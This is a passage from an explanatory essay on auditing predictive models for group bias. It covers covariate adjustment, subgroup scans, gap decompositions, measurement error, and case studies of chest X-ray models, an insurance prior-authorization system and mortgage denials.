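Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjustment can mislead when the model fits its data poorly. If the groups differ only in their covariate mix, a very poor model that does not use group membership passes the adjusted test, just as the best possible model does.

For example, the essay grader would pass an audit that adjusted for topic. But suppose the developer trained it mostly on essays from girls' schools, where few students chose topic A, so it never learned to grade that topic. The harm to boys would then come from the developer's failure to collect enough essays like theirs, and an auditor who reported "no gender bias" would be telling the developer there was nothing to fix.

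Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones and choosing the control variables based on knowledge of how the data arose. I would add the reverse test described above. If the model does badly on the covariate within every group, the audit has found a real fault, even if it isn't gender bias.

### Conditional Bias Scan

A subgroup search can adjust for the covariate from the start. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents one such method, Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor picks a protected group, such as boys, and the algorithm searches within it for the subgroup that the model treats most differently from similar people outside the group.

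Its null hypothesis is that the result is independent of group membership once we know the covariates and one further variable. The auditor can choose the result and that variable in two main ways:

- *Separation* compares the model's predictions among people with the same true outcome and covariates.
- *Sufficiency* compares the true outcomes among people with the same prediction and covariates.

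For a grader that passes or fails essays, a separation scan would test whether boys fail more often than girls who wrote on the same topic and received the same result from human raters. If only the topic affects the grader's decisions, the null hypothesis that boys do not fail more often is true, and a flag on boys would be a false discovery. The tests in the previous section lack this property.

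The algorithm first estimates how boys would fare if gender made no difference. It fits a model for the probability *p* that a student with given covariates is a boy, then gives each girl a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*). A girl who wrote on topic A gets a weight of 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.7, which is the ratio of boys to girls on that topic. A girl on topic B gets 0.21 and a girl on topic C gets 1. After weighting, the 300 girls have the same mix of topics as the boys. The algorithm then uses these weights to fit a second model to the girls' results, and uses that model to predict a result for every boy.

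Next, it searches for the subgroup of boys whose actual results differ most from the expected ones. For yes-or-no results, it models the odds of failing in a subgroup as *q* times the expected odds, finds the *q* that fits best, and scores the subgroup by how much better this fits than *q* = 1. If the second model predicts that 20 out of 100 boys will fail and 30 do, the best *q* is 1.71 and the score is 2.8. The same rates among 1,000 boys would score 28, so larger subgroups score higher when the disparity is equal.

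Checking every subgroup would take too long, so the algorithm works on one covariate at a time. For a covariate with ten values, it can find the best set of values by checking at most 19 sets instead of 1,023. It cycles through the covariates until the score stops rising, then restarts from random points because the first answer may not be the best overall.

A search over so many subgroups will always find one that looks biased, so the last step is a permutation test. It compares the highest score with the highest scores that the same search finds when there is no bias. This corrects for the search, as the Benjamini-Hochberg and Bonferroni procedures correct for multiple tests.

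Boxer and colleagues compared four versions of the scan with two other auditing methods: GerryFair, which implements the approach of Kearns and colleagues, and Multiaccuracy Boost, which looks for groups where a model is inaccurate and corrects its predictions. They built 100 data sets from the real characteristics of defendants in the COMPAS data, with invented outcomes and predictions. In each, they made the predictions too high for a random subgroup of a random protected group and left the predictions for similar people outside the group unchanged. They then measured accuracy as the number of people in both the true and the detected subgroup, divided by the number in either.

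All four versions of the scan were more accurate than Multiaccuracy Boost and GerryFair. The advantage was largest for small, specific subgroups. When the bias affected the entire protected group, Multiaccuracy Boost did about as well as the scan, and so did GerryFair for one of the two kinds of bias.

This comparison favours the scan a little, because the researchers inserted the kind of bias it looks for, and the other methods were not designed to compare a protected group with similar people outside it. The simulations also omit the case that matters most here, in which the model penalises a covariate equally inside and outside the protected group, as the essay grader does. The null hypothesis implies that the scan should flag nothing in that case if both of its models are right, but the simulations don't measure how often it flags something anyway.

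Boxer and colleagues did test another kind of false alarm. They raised both the true risk and the predicted risk for a subgroup, so the predictions stayed correct on average, but the separation scans still flagged the subgroup. When a group's real risk is higher for reasons that aren't among the covariates, a well-calibrated model will also give higher scores to the group's members who don't have the outcome. The sufficiency scan for predictions and both competing methods were robust to this change.

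In the COMPAS data, the separation scans flagged Black men. COMPAS had rated 44% of Black men who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 19% of other men who did not reoffend. The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against Black defendants. Unlike the COMPAS audits in the previous section, these scans compared Black defendants with others who had similar recorded characteristics, so age and prior offences are less likely to explain the flag. But a difference in reoffending rates that those records don't capture could still explain it.

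The scan also depends on its two models. If either is badly specified, the expected results will be wrong and the scan may flag the wrong people. Boxer and colleagues think the models fit COMPAS well, partly because their findings agree with earlier research. They advise other users to check the fit.

### An adjusted audit of insurance approvals

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes a company's audit of its own product, in which there was little to adjust. Anterior makes a system for prior authorization, the process in which a US health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. The system either recommends approval or passes the case to a human, and never recommends a denial.

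They compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They compared groups by error rate rather than approval rate, because men and women, or young and old, often need different treatments under different guidelines. Both wrongful approvals and unnecessary referrals counted as errors, and the overall error rate was 6%.

Error rates can still mislead if some guidelines are harder to apply than others and the groups' cases fall under different guidelines. Guideline is the covariate here, like essay topic. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with a term for each of the 27 guidelines, the protected attribute and one other demographic variable. They used it to predict the error rate if every case had come from one group, then from the other, and took the difference. They had decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 percentage points in either direction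 would not matter in practice.

| Attribute | Cases | Error rates before adjustment | Size of adjusted gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6,505 | Women 5.8%, men 6.3% | 0.2 to 0.5 | Within tolerance |
| Age | 6,786 | 22–50 5.8%, over 50 6.3% | 0.2 to 0.3 | Within tolerance |
| Income, judged by type of insurance plan | 1,929 | Low 5.9%, high 5.7% | 0.3 to 0.6 | Within tolerance |
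| Race | 920 | Non-white 6.7%, white 7.3% | 0.1 to 0.3 | Inconclusive |

The adjusted gaps are ranges because each attribute has three estimates, one for each additional variable. No attribute was flagged before adjustment, and adjustment did not change any conclusion. The check was still worth making because a group's easier mix of guidelines can mask a bias against it, just as the topic penalty could mask a bonus for boys.

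The result for race shows how adjustment can reduce precision in a small sample. The records stated the patient's race in only 13% of cases. Before adjustment, the 95% interval for the racial gap ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just inside the tolerance. After adjustment, it was about 10 points wide and crossed the limit in every version. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly didn't treat even the first interval as proof of equality, since a sample of that size had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

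The tolerance is wide, however. With an overall error rate of 6%, the system could still pass if its error rate were 5% for one group and 9%, nearly twice as high, for another. Another weakness is that the test adds together wrongful approvals, which get a patient the treatment, and unnecessary referrals, which make the patient wait. If the system made more wrongful approvals for men and more unnecessary referrals for women, the totals could be equal while women waited longer.

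Selvaraj and colleagues report that most guidelines had cases from both groups, including all 27 for sex and 21 of 24 for race. But they counted any guideline with at least one case from each group. By the effective-sample formula, a guideline with 300 white patients and one non-white patient provides no more information about race than a guideline with two of each.

### Dividing a gap among several covariates

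Adjusting for everything at once shows how much of a gap remains, but not which covariate accounts for the rest. Economists who study pay gaps have a standard tool for this, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after three researchers who published versions of it in 1955 and 1973. It extends the omitted-variable formula by letting each covariate have a different effect in each group. For the essay grader, with girls as the reference group:

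**gap = sum of (difference in a covariate's mean × its effect for girls) + sum of (the covariate's mean for boys × difference in its effect)**

The first sum is the part due to boys and girls writing different essays. The second is the part due to the grader treating similar essays differently, including any fixed penalty on boys.

Suppose that 50% of boys and 30% of girls write short essays, and that the grader takes 0.3 points off topic A, 0.2 off short essays and 0.05 off every boy's essay:

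| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.55 × −0.3 | −0.165 | 65% |
| Length | 0.20 × −0.2 | −0.040 | 16% |
| Penalty on boys | | −0.050 | 20% |
| Total | | −0.255 | 100% |

(The shares do not sum exactly because of rounding.) This breakdown is more useful to a developer than a single adjusted gap because the developer can use it to rank the repairs. Fixing the topic penalty would remove about two-thirds of the difference between boys and girls.

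The answer can depend on which group is the reference. Suppose instead that length doesn't matter and the grader takes 0.3 points off girls' essays on topic A but 0.4 off boys'. The total gap is −0.235. The difference in topics accounts for −0.165 of it (70%) using the girls' penalty and −0.22 (94%) using the boys'. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor should report both. The Berkeley figures varied for a similar reason.

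The standard decomposition also assumes linear effects, which is often false for machine-learning models. An obvious extension is to fit a flexible model for each group, split each model into a baseline plus a part for each covariate, and compare the parts. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that two popular ways of splitting the models can misattribute the differences between groups, even in very simple cases.

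One of them, functional ANOVA, centres each part so that it averages zero over the group's own data. Apply this to the original grader, which treats boys and girls identically:

| Part of the model | Girls' version | Boys' version | Reported difference in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.045 | −0.21 | −0.165 |
| Topic | −0.3 × (topic A − 0.15) | −0.3 × (topic A − 0.70) | +0.165 |

The last column averages each difference over the girls' essays and should contain only zeros. Instead, it appears to show that the grader takes 0.165 points off every boy and makes up for it in how it treats topic. These two errors cancel, so the total for unequal treatment is still zero, and the figure of −0.165 for the difference in topics is also correct. But an auditor who looked only at the baseline would see an apparent direct penalty on boys, so the adjustment would have produced the kind of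 false attribution it was meant to prevent.

Quintero and colleagues prove that, for a model that adds up the effects of independent covariates, functional ANOVA avoids this error only if each effect has the same average in both groups. That would rarely be true in an audit concerned with a correlated covariate. The other method, accumulated local effects, fails in an example where two covariates interact.

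They trace the problem to decompositions whose parts depend on the mix of covariates in the data. For discrete covariates, such as topics, they prove under mild conditions that a decomposition is safe for every possible mix only if its parts do not depend on the mix. They conjecture that something similar holds for continuous covariates. One older version of functional ANOVA meets the condition by weighting every combination of covariates equally, but it may rely on the model's predictions for combinations that rarely occur in the data, where a flexible model can predict almost anything.

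For a single audit, a simpler fix is to centre both groups' models on the same essays, such as all 600. Both baselines are then −0.1275, both topic parts are −0.3 × (topic A − 0.425), and every reported difference in treatment is correctly zero.

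## Chest X-ray audits before and after adjustment

Two disputes about models that read chest X-rays show how adjustment can affect an audit's flag on real data. In one, models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other, and much of the gap seems to come from a medical device visible in the images. In the other, models missed disease more often in Black patients, and the same adjustment nearly removed one racial gap but left another unchanged.

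Most of this research uses three public X-ray collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, so some labels are wrong. The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

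### A sex gap that reverses between datasets

In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues found that some X-ray models did worse for one sex even when all the training images came from that sex. One suggested reason was that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* on several conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaking into the space around a lung makes it collapse.

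Researchers trained models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using one image per patient. On NIH images, the models detected pneumothorax better in men, even after training only on women. On CheXpert images, they detected it better in women.

The researchers then cropped the bottom two-fifths off each image to remove the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Cropping also removes part of the lungs, so this test is imperfect. The reversal is stronger evidence, because a fixed difference in anatomy should favour the same sex in both datasets.

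Weng and colleagues also tested each model on images from the dataset it was not trained on. A large sex gap appeared only on NIH images, regardless of which dataset the model was trained on. This suggested that the gap came from something in the test images, but they did not know what.

### Chest drains and slice discovery

The standard treatment for pneumothorax is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A model can score well by detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung, but that doesn't help undiagnosed patients, who don't have a drain yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 when every pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain, and 0.77 when none did. The difference was larger on NIH images, where the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66.

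Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, connected the drains to the sex gap. They used slice discovery, a kind of subgroup search for data that has no column for the relevant covariate. Their version works like this:

1. For each image, take the numbers that the model computes just before its final decision.
2. Compress them to 128 numbers, using an extra layer trained on the same diagnosis.
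3. Group similar images into clusters, keeping images with and without the disease apart.
4. Rank the clusters by the mean squared difference between the model's predicted probability and the true label.
5. Look at the best and worst clusters and work out what their images have in common.

A person has to recognise the drain in the clusters the algorithm finds. The paper reports fewer drains than average in the worst clusters without pneumothorax and more in the worst clusters with it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model relied on drains. This is probably a reporting error, because the researchers also found that the model was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, for both sexes and in both datasets.

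Evaluating images with and without the disease separately also keeps an audit from mistaking differences in prevalence for differences in model performance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model for detecting enlarged hearts and found subgroups in which between 8% and 61% of patients had the condition. Suppose a model catches half of all enlarged hearts and correctly clears 90% of normal ones in every subgroup. Its accuracy would still be 87% in the subgroup with 8% prevalence and 66% in the one with 61%.

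### Balancing the drains

Olesen and colleagues had drain labels for some of the images:

| Share of images with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| NIH, without pneumothorax | No labels | No labels |

These shares could explain why the gap reverses. In CheXpert, more men than women have a drain but no pneumothorax, so a model that relies on drains gives more false alarms for men. In the NIH data, men with pneumothorax are more likely to have a drain than women with pneumothorax, which makes the men's cases easier to detect.

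A crude model that uses only the presence of a drain shows how large the effect could be. Its AUC would be 0.5 plus half the difference in drain rates between people with and without the disease. In CheXpert, that gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, although the model does not use sex.

The researchers then compared real models' AUCs for men and women in CheXpert, first with drains at their natural frequency and then with drains equally common in both sexes. The sex gap was significant in the first comparison (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1). They concluded that reliance on drains caused a large part of the gap.

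The second result does not prove that the remaining gap is zero. Suppose the gap was 0.04 before balancing and 0.015 afterwards, each with a standard error of 0.01. The p-values would be below 0.001 and about 0.13, the same pattern as in the study. The 95% confidence interval for the second gap would run from −0.005 to 0.035, so the true gap could be zero or nearly as large as before. A better analysis would test how much the gap shrank, or set a tolerance in advance and check whether the whole interval fell within it, as the insurance audit did.

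The evidence has other limits. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so the ten training runs behind each comparison shared a small pool of test images instead of using independent samples of patients. Non-experts supplied many of the labels and discarded images they could not agree on. The best and worst clusters also differed in patients' other illnesses, which Olesen and colleagues mention as another possible explanation. Balancing the drains was impossible in the NIH data, where Weng and colleagues had found the large gap, because images without pneumothorax had no drain labels.

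Still, drains explain the gap better than anatomy does, because they account for its direction in both datasets. They also call for a different repair. A developer who blamed the gap on sex might add more images of women, but the model would still miss pneumothorax in untreated patients of either sex.

Slice discovery also produced a new suspect for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Olesen and colleagues labelled 100 images from each of four clusters for the wires of a heart monitor:

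| | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% had wires | 10% had wires |
| With atelectasis | 50% had wires | 99% had wires |

The model seems to treat the wires as a sign of disease. The researchers suggest this may explain a sex gap in detecting atelectasis, but they did not report how often men and women had wires or compare the sexes after balancing the groups for wires.

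### Drains in newer models

Newer models have the same problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained models on small pneumothoraxes. With a simple classifier on top, most did well when a chest tube was present, but none did better than chance when it was absent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models that learn from images and text together, and five detected pneumothorax better when a chest tube was present.

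In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference in one such model. On NIH images, its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and there was no notable difference between men and women. One would expect this if drains had caused the sex gap in earlier models and this model relied on them less.

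But the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another model. The researchers looked closely at five images and found a drain in three that the model had labelled as having none. Such errors mix patients with and without drains, which can hide a real difference between the two groups. The researchers also did not compare men and women after balancing the drains, so this is weak support for the explanation.

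### The underdiagnosis dispute

The second case began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models on all three collections, separately and combined, using a total of 707,626 images. One label, "no finding", means that the X-ray shows no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with disease whom the model labels "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide who sees a doctor first, these patients could have to wait.

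In MIMIC, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rate was higher for men and patients over 80, though the estimate for the over-80s was based on only 37 "no finding" images.

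Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. The pattern counts against noise, but it would also appear if one group's scores were shifted for some other reason, such as age, and the model used the same cut-off for everyone.

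Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, pointing out that the groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, so a single cut-off would be expected to produce unequal error rates. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of white women and 21% of Black women under 40. Another published comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), raised the same general problem.

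They also objected to the labels. Suppose doctors missed disease in ten Black patients and recorded them as healthy. Judged by those labels, a model that repeats the doctors' mistake is right about all ten patients, and a model that detects the disease is wrong about all ten. The audit could therefore miss an unfair model and flag a fair one. Assuming the test labels are correct does not solve this. The training and test labels were split at random from the same source, so the training labels would be correct too, and the model could not have learned the doctors' bias from them.

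This is a strong argument against the claim that the models learned and amplified doctors' underdiagnosis. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bias, since a model can also do badly for a group that is underrepresented in its training data. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, that the original authors' reply agreed with points about differences in disease prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

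### Resampling the test set

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the objection about group differences. They trained similar models on CheXpert and MIMIC and resampled the test sets so that white, Asian and Black patients appeared in equal numbers, with similar ages and rates of disease. Resampling serves the same purpose as weighting the cases.

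The researchers examined "no finding" and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For each, they chose one cut-off for all patients that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. Their results are shown here as errors per 100 scans:

| Error | Dataset | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present, model says "no finding" | CheXpert | Original | 20 | 20 | 23 |
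| | | Resampled | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| | MIMIC | Original | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| | | Resampled | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Effusion present, model misses it | CheXpert | Original | 23 | 22 | 29 |
| | | Resampled | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| | MIMIC | Original | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| | | Resampled | 15 | 18 | 20 |

After adjustment, the gap between Black and white patients for "no finding" fell from 3 points to zero in CheXpert and from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC. For effusion, it stayed at 6 points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC. The same adjustment cleared one flag and confirmed another in the same models and patients. Pfohl and colleagues found a similar contrast between their two census tasks.

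Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. This is right for CheXpert, where the AUC after resampling was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. But in MIMIC, the AUC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89). The model missed more of their effusions there because the shared cut-off was too strict for them, which also gave them fewer false alarms. Black patients with an effusion are worse off in both datasets, but in MIMIC a different cut-off could help them without a new model.

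They also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The underdiagnosis rate for Black patients was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC, whichever dataset the model was trained on. As with the pneumothorax gap, this suggests that the test images matter more than the training data, although two datasets from American hospitals could share a bias.

Resampling cannot correct labels that are wrong more often for one group, as Glocker and colleagues acknowledge. It also adds no new patients. In CheXpert, the test set contained only 312 scans of healthy Black patients. After resampling, the 95% interval for how often the model correctly recognised these patients narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82%, because some scans appeared many times and the calculation counted each copy as a separate scan.

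Resampling to make the racial groups comparable can also open a gap between women and men. Before resampling, the CheXpert model recognised 79% of both healthy women and healthy men. Afterwards, it recognised 78% of healthy women and 82% of healthy men.

### Audits since the dispute

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and their written reports, on five datasets. They again found more underdiagnosis among women, younger patients and Black patients. They also found that disease rates differed between the groups, but reported the raw, unadjusted differences in error rates. They used a balanced sample only to test how well the model and radiologists could guess patients' age, sex and race.

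The comparison with radiologists helps a little. On the same 666 CheXpert images, the model's gaps were larger than those of three radiologists, so some groups' images being harder to read can't fully explain the model's gaps. But the model may respond to age or equipment in ways that a radiologist does not, so the comparison can't separate race from those covariates. The p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, aren't strong evidence either. Values that small are implausible for 666 images and probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent data.

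Other recent audits do adjust for differences between groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) redrew its MIMIC test set to equalise group sizes and disease prevalence, but another covariate, such as chest drains, could still cause a performance gap between groups.

In the largest follow-up, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray models, each for one of 13 findings, and compared racial groups while holding more and more factors fixed. An X-ray's "view" is whether the rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

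| Held fixed | Models with a significant racial gap in AUC | Models with a significant racial gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 117 |
| Hospital | 0 | 114 |
| Hospital and view | 0 | 102 |
| Hospital and age band | 0 | 103 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 0 | 88 |

The hospital was an important covariate. All the Hispanic patients in the comparison came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races in a pooled audit. But most of the gaps in false positives remained after every adjustment.

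Age does not explain all of the missed disease either. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model detected a finding in 50 of every 100 X-rays that showed it for Hispanic patients and 70 of every 100 for white patients. It also gave fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients, at 13 per 100 compared with 28 per 100 for white patients. These models looked for specific findings and the comparison didn't equalise disease prevalence, so this does not contradict the "no finding" result of Glocker and colleagues. But it does show that their result doesn't establish that X-ray models in general are unbiased.

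Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the zeros in the AUC column do not prove equality. In CheXpert, the racial gap for a typical model had to be about 0.065 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests, so the gap of 0.02 that Glocker and colleagues found for effusion would usually go undetected.

Insurance type was a clearer case of false attribution. With only the hospital held fixed, 116 of the 117 models had significantly different false positive rates across insurance types, but only 18 did within age bands. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays under Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, compared with 28% under Medicaid and 32% under private insurance. Splitting patients by age also made the groups smaller, so real gaps were harder to detect. The median gap fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected from chance alone rose from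 0.020 to 0.054.

Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine each group's cut-off before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned against separate cut-offs by race, partly because racial categories have unclear boundaries and small groups give unreliable estimates. Setting the cut-off by a covariate avoids both problems. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter in which choosing a separate cut-off for each X-ray view reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis.

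## When adjustment leaves a false flag or hides a real bias

Adjustment works only if the dataset records the right covariate accurately and both groups include people with similar values of it. The chest X-ray audits often did not meet these conditions, because many drain labels were missing or unreliable. In such cases, a false flag on a protected attribute can remain after adjustment. Adjustment can also hide a real bias if the covariate is itself a product of discrimination.

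### Mislabelled essays

Suppose the auditor of the essay grader records only whether each essay is on topic A, and gets this wrong for a random 10% of the essays on topic A and a random 10% of the rest.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Essays labelled A | 66% | 22% |
| Share of those really on A | 95.5% | 61.4% |
| Essays not labelled A | 34% | 78% |
| Share of those really on A | 20.6% | 1.9% |

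Few girls choose topic A, so mistakes make up a large share of the girls' essays that carry its label. Among essays labelled A, boys lose 0.3 × 0.955 = 0.286 points on average and girls lose 0.3 × 0.614 = 0.184, which leaves a gap of 0.102. Among the other essays, boys lose 0.062 and girls 0.006, a gap of 0.056. With 300 essays from each gender, the effective samples for these two comparisons are 49.5 and 71.0, so the adjusted gap is

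(49.5 × 0.102 + 71.0 × 0.056) / 120.5 = 0.075 points.

This adjustment leaves 45% of the original 0.165 gap, even though the grader doesn't use gender. If the grader's errors vary as much as they did in the earlier retest, an adjusted audit would flag gender about 30% of the time with 600 essays, about 80% with 2,400, and 99% with 6,000. With correct labels, the rate would stay at 5% for any sample size.

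There is a shortcut for this calculation. The reliability of a recorded covariate is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not mistakes. If we measure it within each gender and pool the results, then

**gap left by the covariate = its original contribution × (1 − reliability)**

| Wrong labels | Reliability | Gap left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.009 |
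| 5% | 0.74 | 0.043 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.120 |

A label that is right nine times out of ten has a reliability of only 0.55 here. The formula assumes that mistakes are equally common for boys and girls. If they aren't, the remaining gap could be larger or smaller.

### Larger samples and noisier covariates

Psychologists and epidemiologists have the same problem whenever they "control for" something they measured badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings both tended to rise with temperature. The correlation between the two was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature, as it should. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, the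 correlation was still 0.33 and highly significant. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and ice cream wrongly appeared to matter in 92% of the runs.

They also calculated how often a regression would give a false positive in more ordinary conditions. Here the correlation in the second column is both that between the predictor and the covariate and that between the covariate and the outcome:

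| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker, because a test on a large sample can detect the small part of the confounding left after adjustment.

These figures are based on equal reliability for the predictor and the covariate. The false positive rate is probably higher in a fairness audit, which may record gender almost perfectly but topic badly. If the predictor's reliability is 1 and the covariate's is 0.4, the same calculation for 3,000 people gives a false positive rate of about 87% instead of 48%.

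Westfall and Yarkoni reported that false positives are most common at moderate reliability and become rarer as reliability approaches 0 or 1. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, showed that this peak arises because the reliabilities of the predictor and the covariate move together. When both are near zero, the predictor is so noisy that nobody can detect any association with it, true or false. If the predictor is exact, the false association always shrinks as the covariate's reliability improves, so an auditor with mediocre topic labels would not reduce it by using worse ones.

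In an audit with accurate records of gender, mediocre topic labels are better than none, at least when the labels' errors are random and the effects are linear. Zoh and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over easily to other models, such as logistic regression. They don't dispute the point about sample size, and add that very large studies may also measure their variables worst.

### Correcting for the mistakes

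An auditor who knows the reliability can undo the damage. In the essay example, adjustment reduced the gap from 0.165 to 0.075, a drop of 0.09. If the labels capture only 55% of the real differences in topic, that drop is 55% of topic's contribution. The full contribution is therefore 0.09 / 0.545 = 0.165, which leaves nothing for gender to explain. As a formula:

**corrected gap = raw gap − (raw gap − adjusted gap) / reliability**

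The reliability could come from a sample of essays that people check by hand. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which generalize this correction by treating the true covariate as an unseen quantity behind one or more imperfect measurements. When there is only one measurement of unknown reliability, they suggest checking whether the conclusion changes over a range of assumed values. In the essay example, an assumed reliability of 0.7 would leave boys 0.036 points behind, while 0.5 would put them 0.015 ahead. An auditor who could not narrow the range further shouldn't claim to have found a gender bias.

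In one dataset, 604 adults had completed two personality questionnaires that psychologists think measure the same three traits: extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. Ordinary regressions nevertheless suggested that each questionnaire's version of a trait predicted many everyday behaviours independently of the other's. This almost never happened once the models allowed for measurement error. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so it needs more data.

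### Mortgage denials with and without credit scores

A covariate that nobody recorded has a reliability of zero, so its whole contribution stays in the gap after adjustment. When journalists or researchers report racial gaps in mortgage denials, lenders often object that the gaps include the effects of unrecorded covariates.

US lenders must report their mortgage applications to the federal government, which publishes most of the details but withholds credit scores to protect privacy. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes an analysis by the news organisation The Markup of about 2.4 million applications from the 2019 public records. All were for conventional home-purchase loans, meaning loans without government insurance. In a logistic regression with 17 variables, including income, loan size, debt and property value, every minority group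 still had higher odds of denial. Lenders and their trade groups replied that credit scores and credit histories could explain the difference.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), three economists in the Federal Reserve System, had access to the confidential version of the records, which includes credit scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, they studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants. Their main regression compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans at the same lender. It also controlled for the recommendation of the automated underwriting software that most lenders use, which has no access to race.

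| Group, compared with white applicants | The Markup: odds of denial | Bhutta and colleagues: raw gap in denial rates | Bhutta and colleagues: adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 times | 9.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Latino or Hispanic | 1.4 times | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Asian | 1.5 times, with Pacific Islanders | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

The Markup described its results as how many times "as likely" each group was to be denied, but a logistic regression gives odds ratios. If lenders deny 10% of white applicants, a group with 1.8 times the odds of denial has a denial rate of 16.7%, which makes it 1.67 times as likely to be denied.

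The loans also differ, because Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing and government-backed loans. Their closest match to The Markup's sample is home-purchase loans that meet the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored buyers of mortgages. Among these loans, the adjusted gap in denial rates for Black applicants was 1.5 percentage points, and lenders denied about 5% of all applicants, which very roughly corresponds to 1.3 times the odds of denial.

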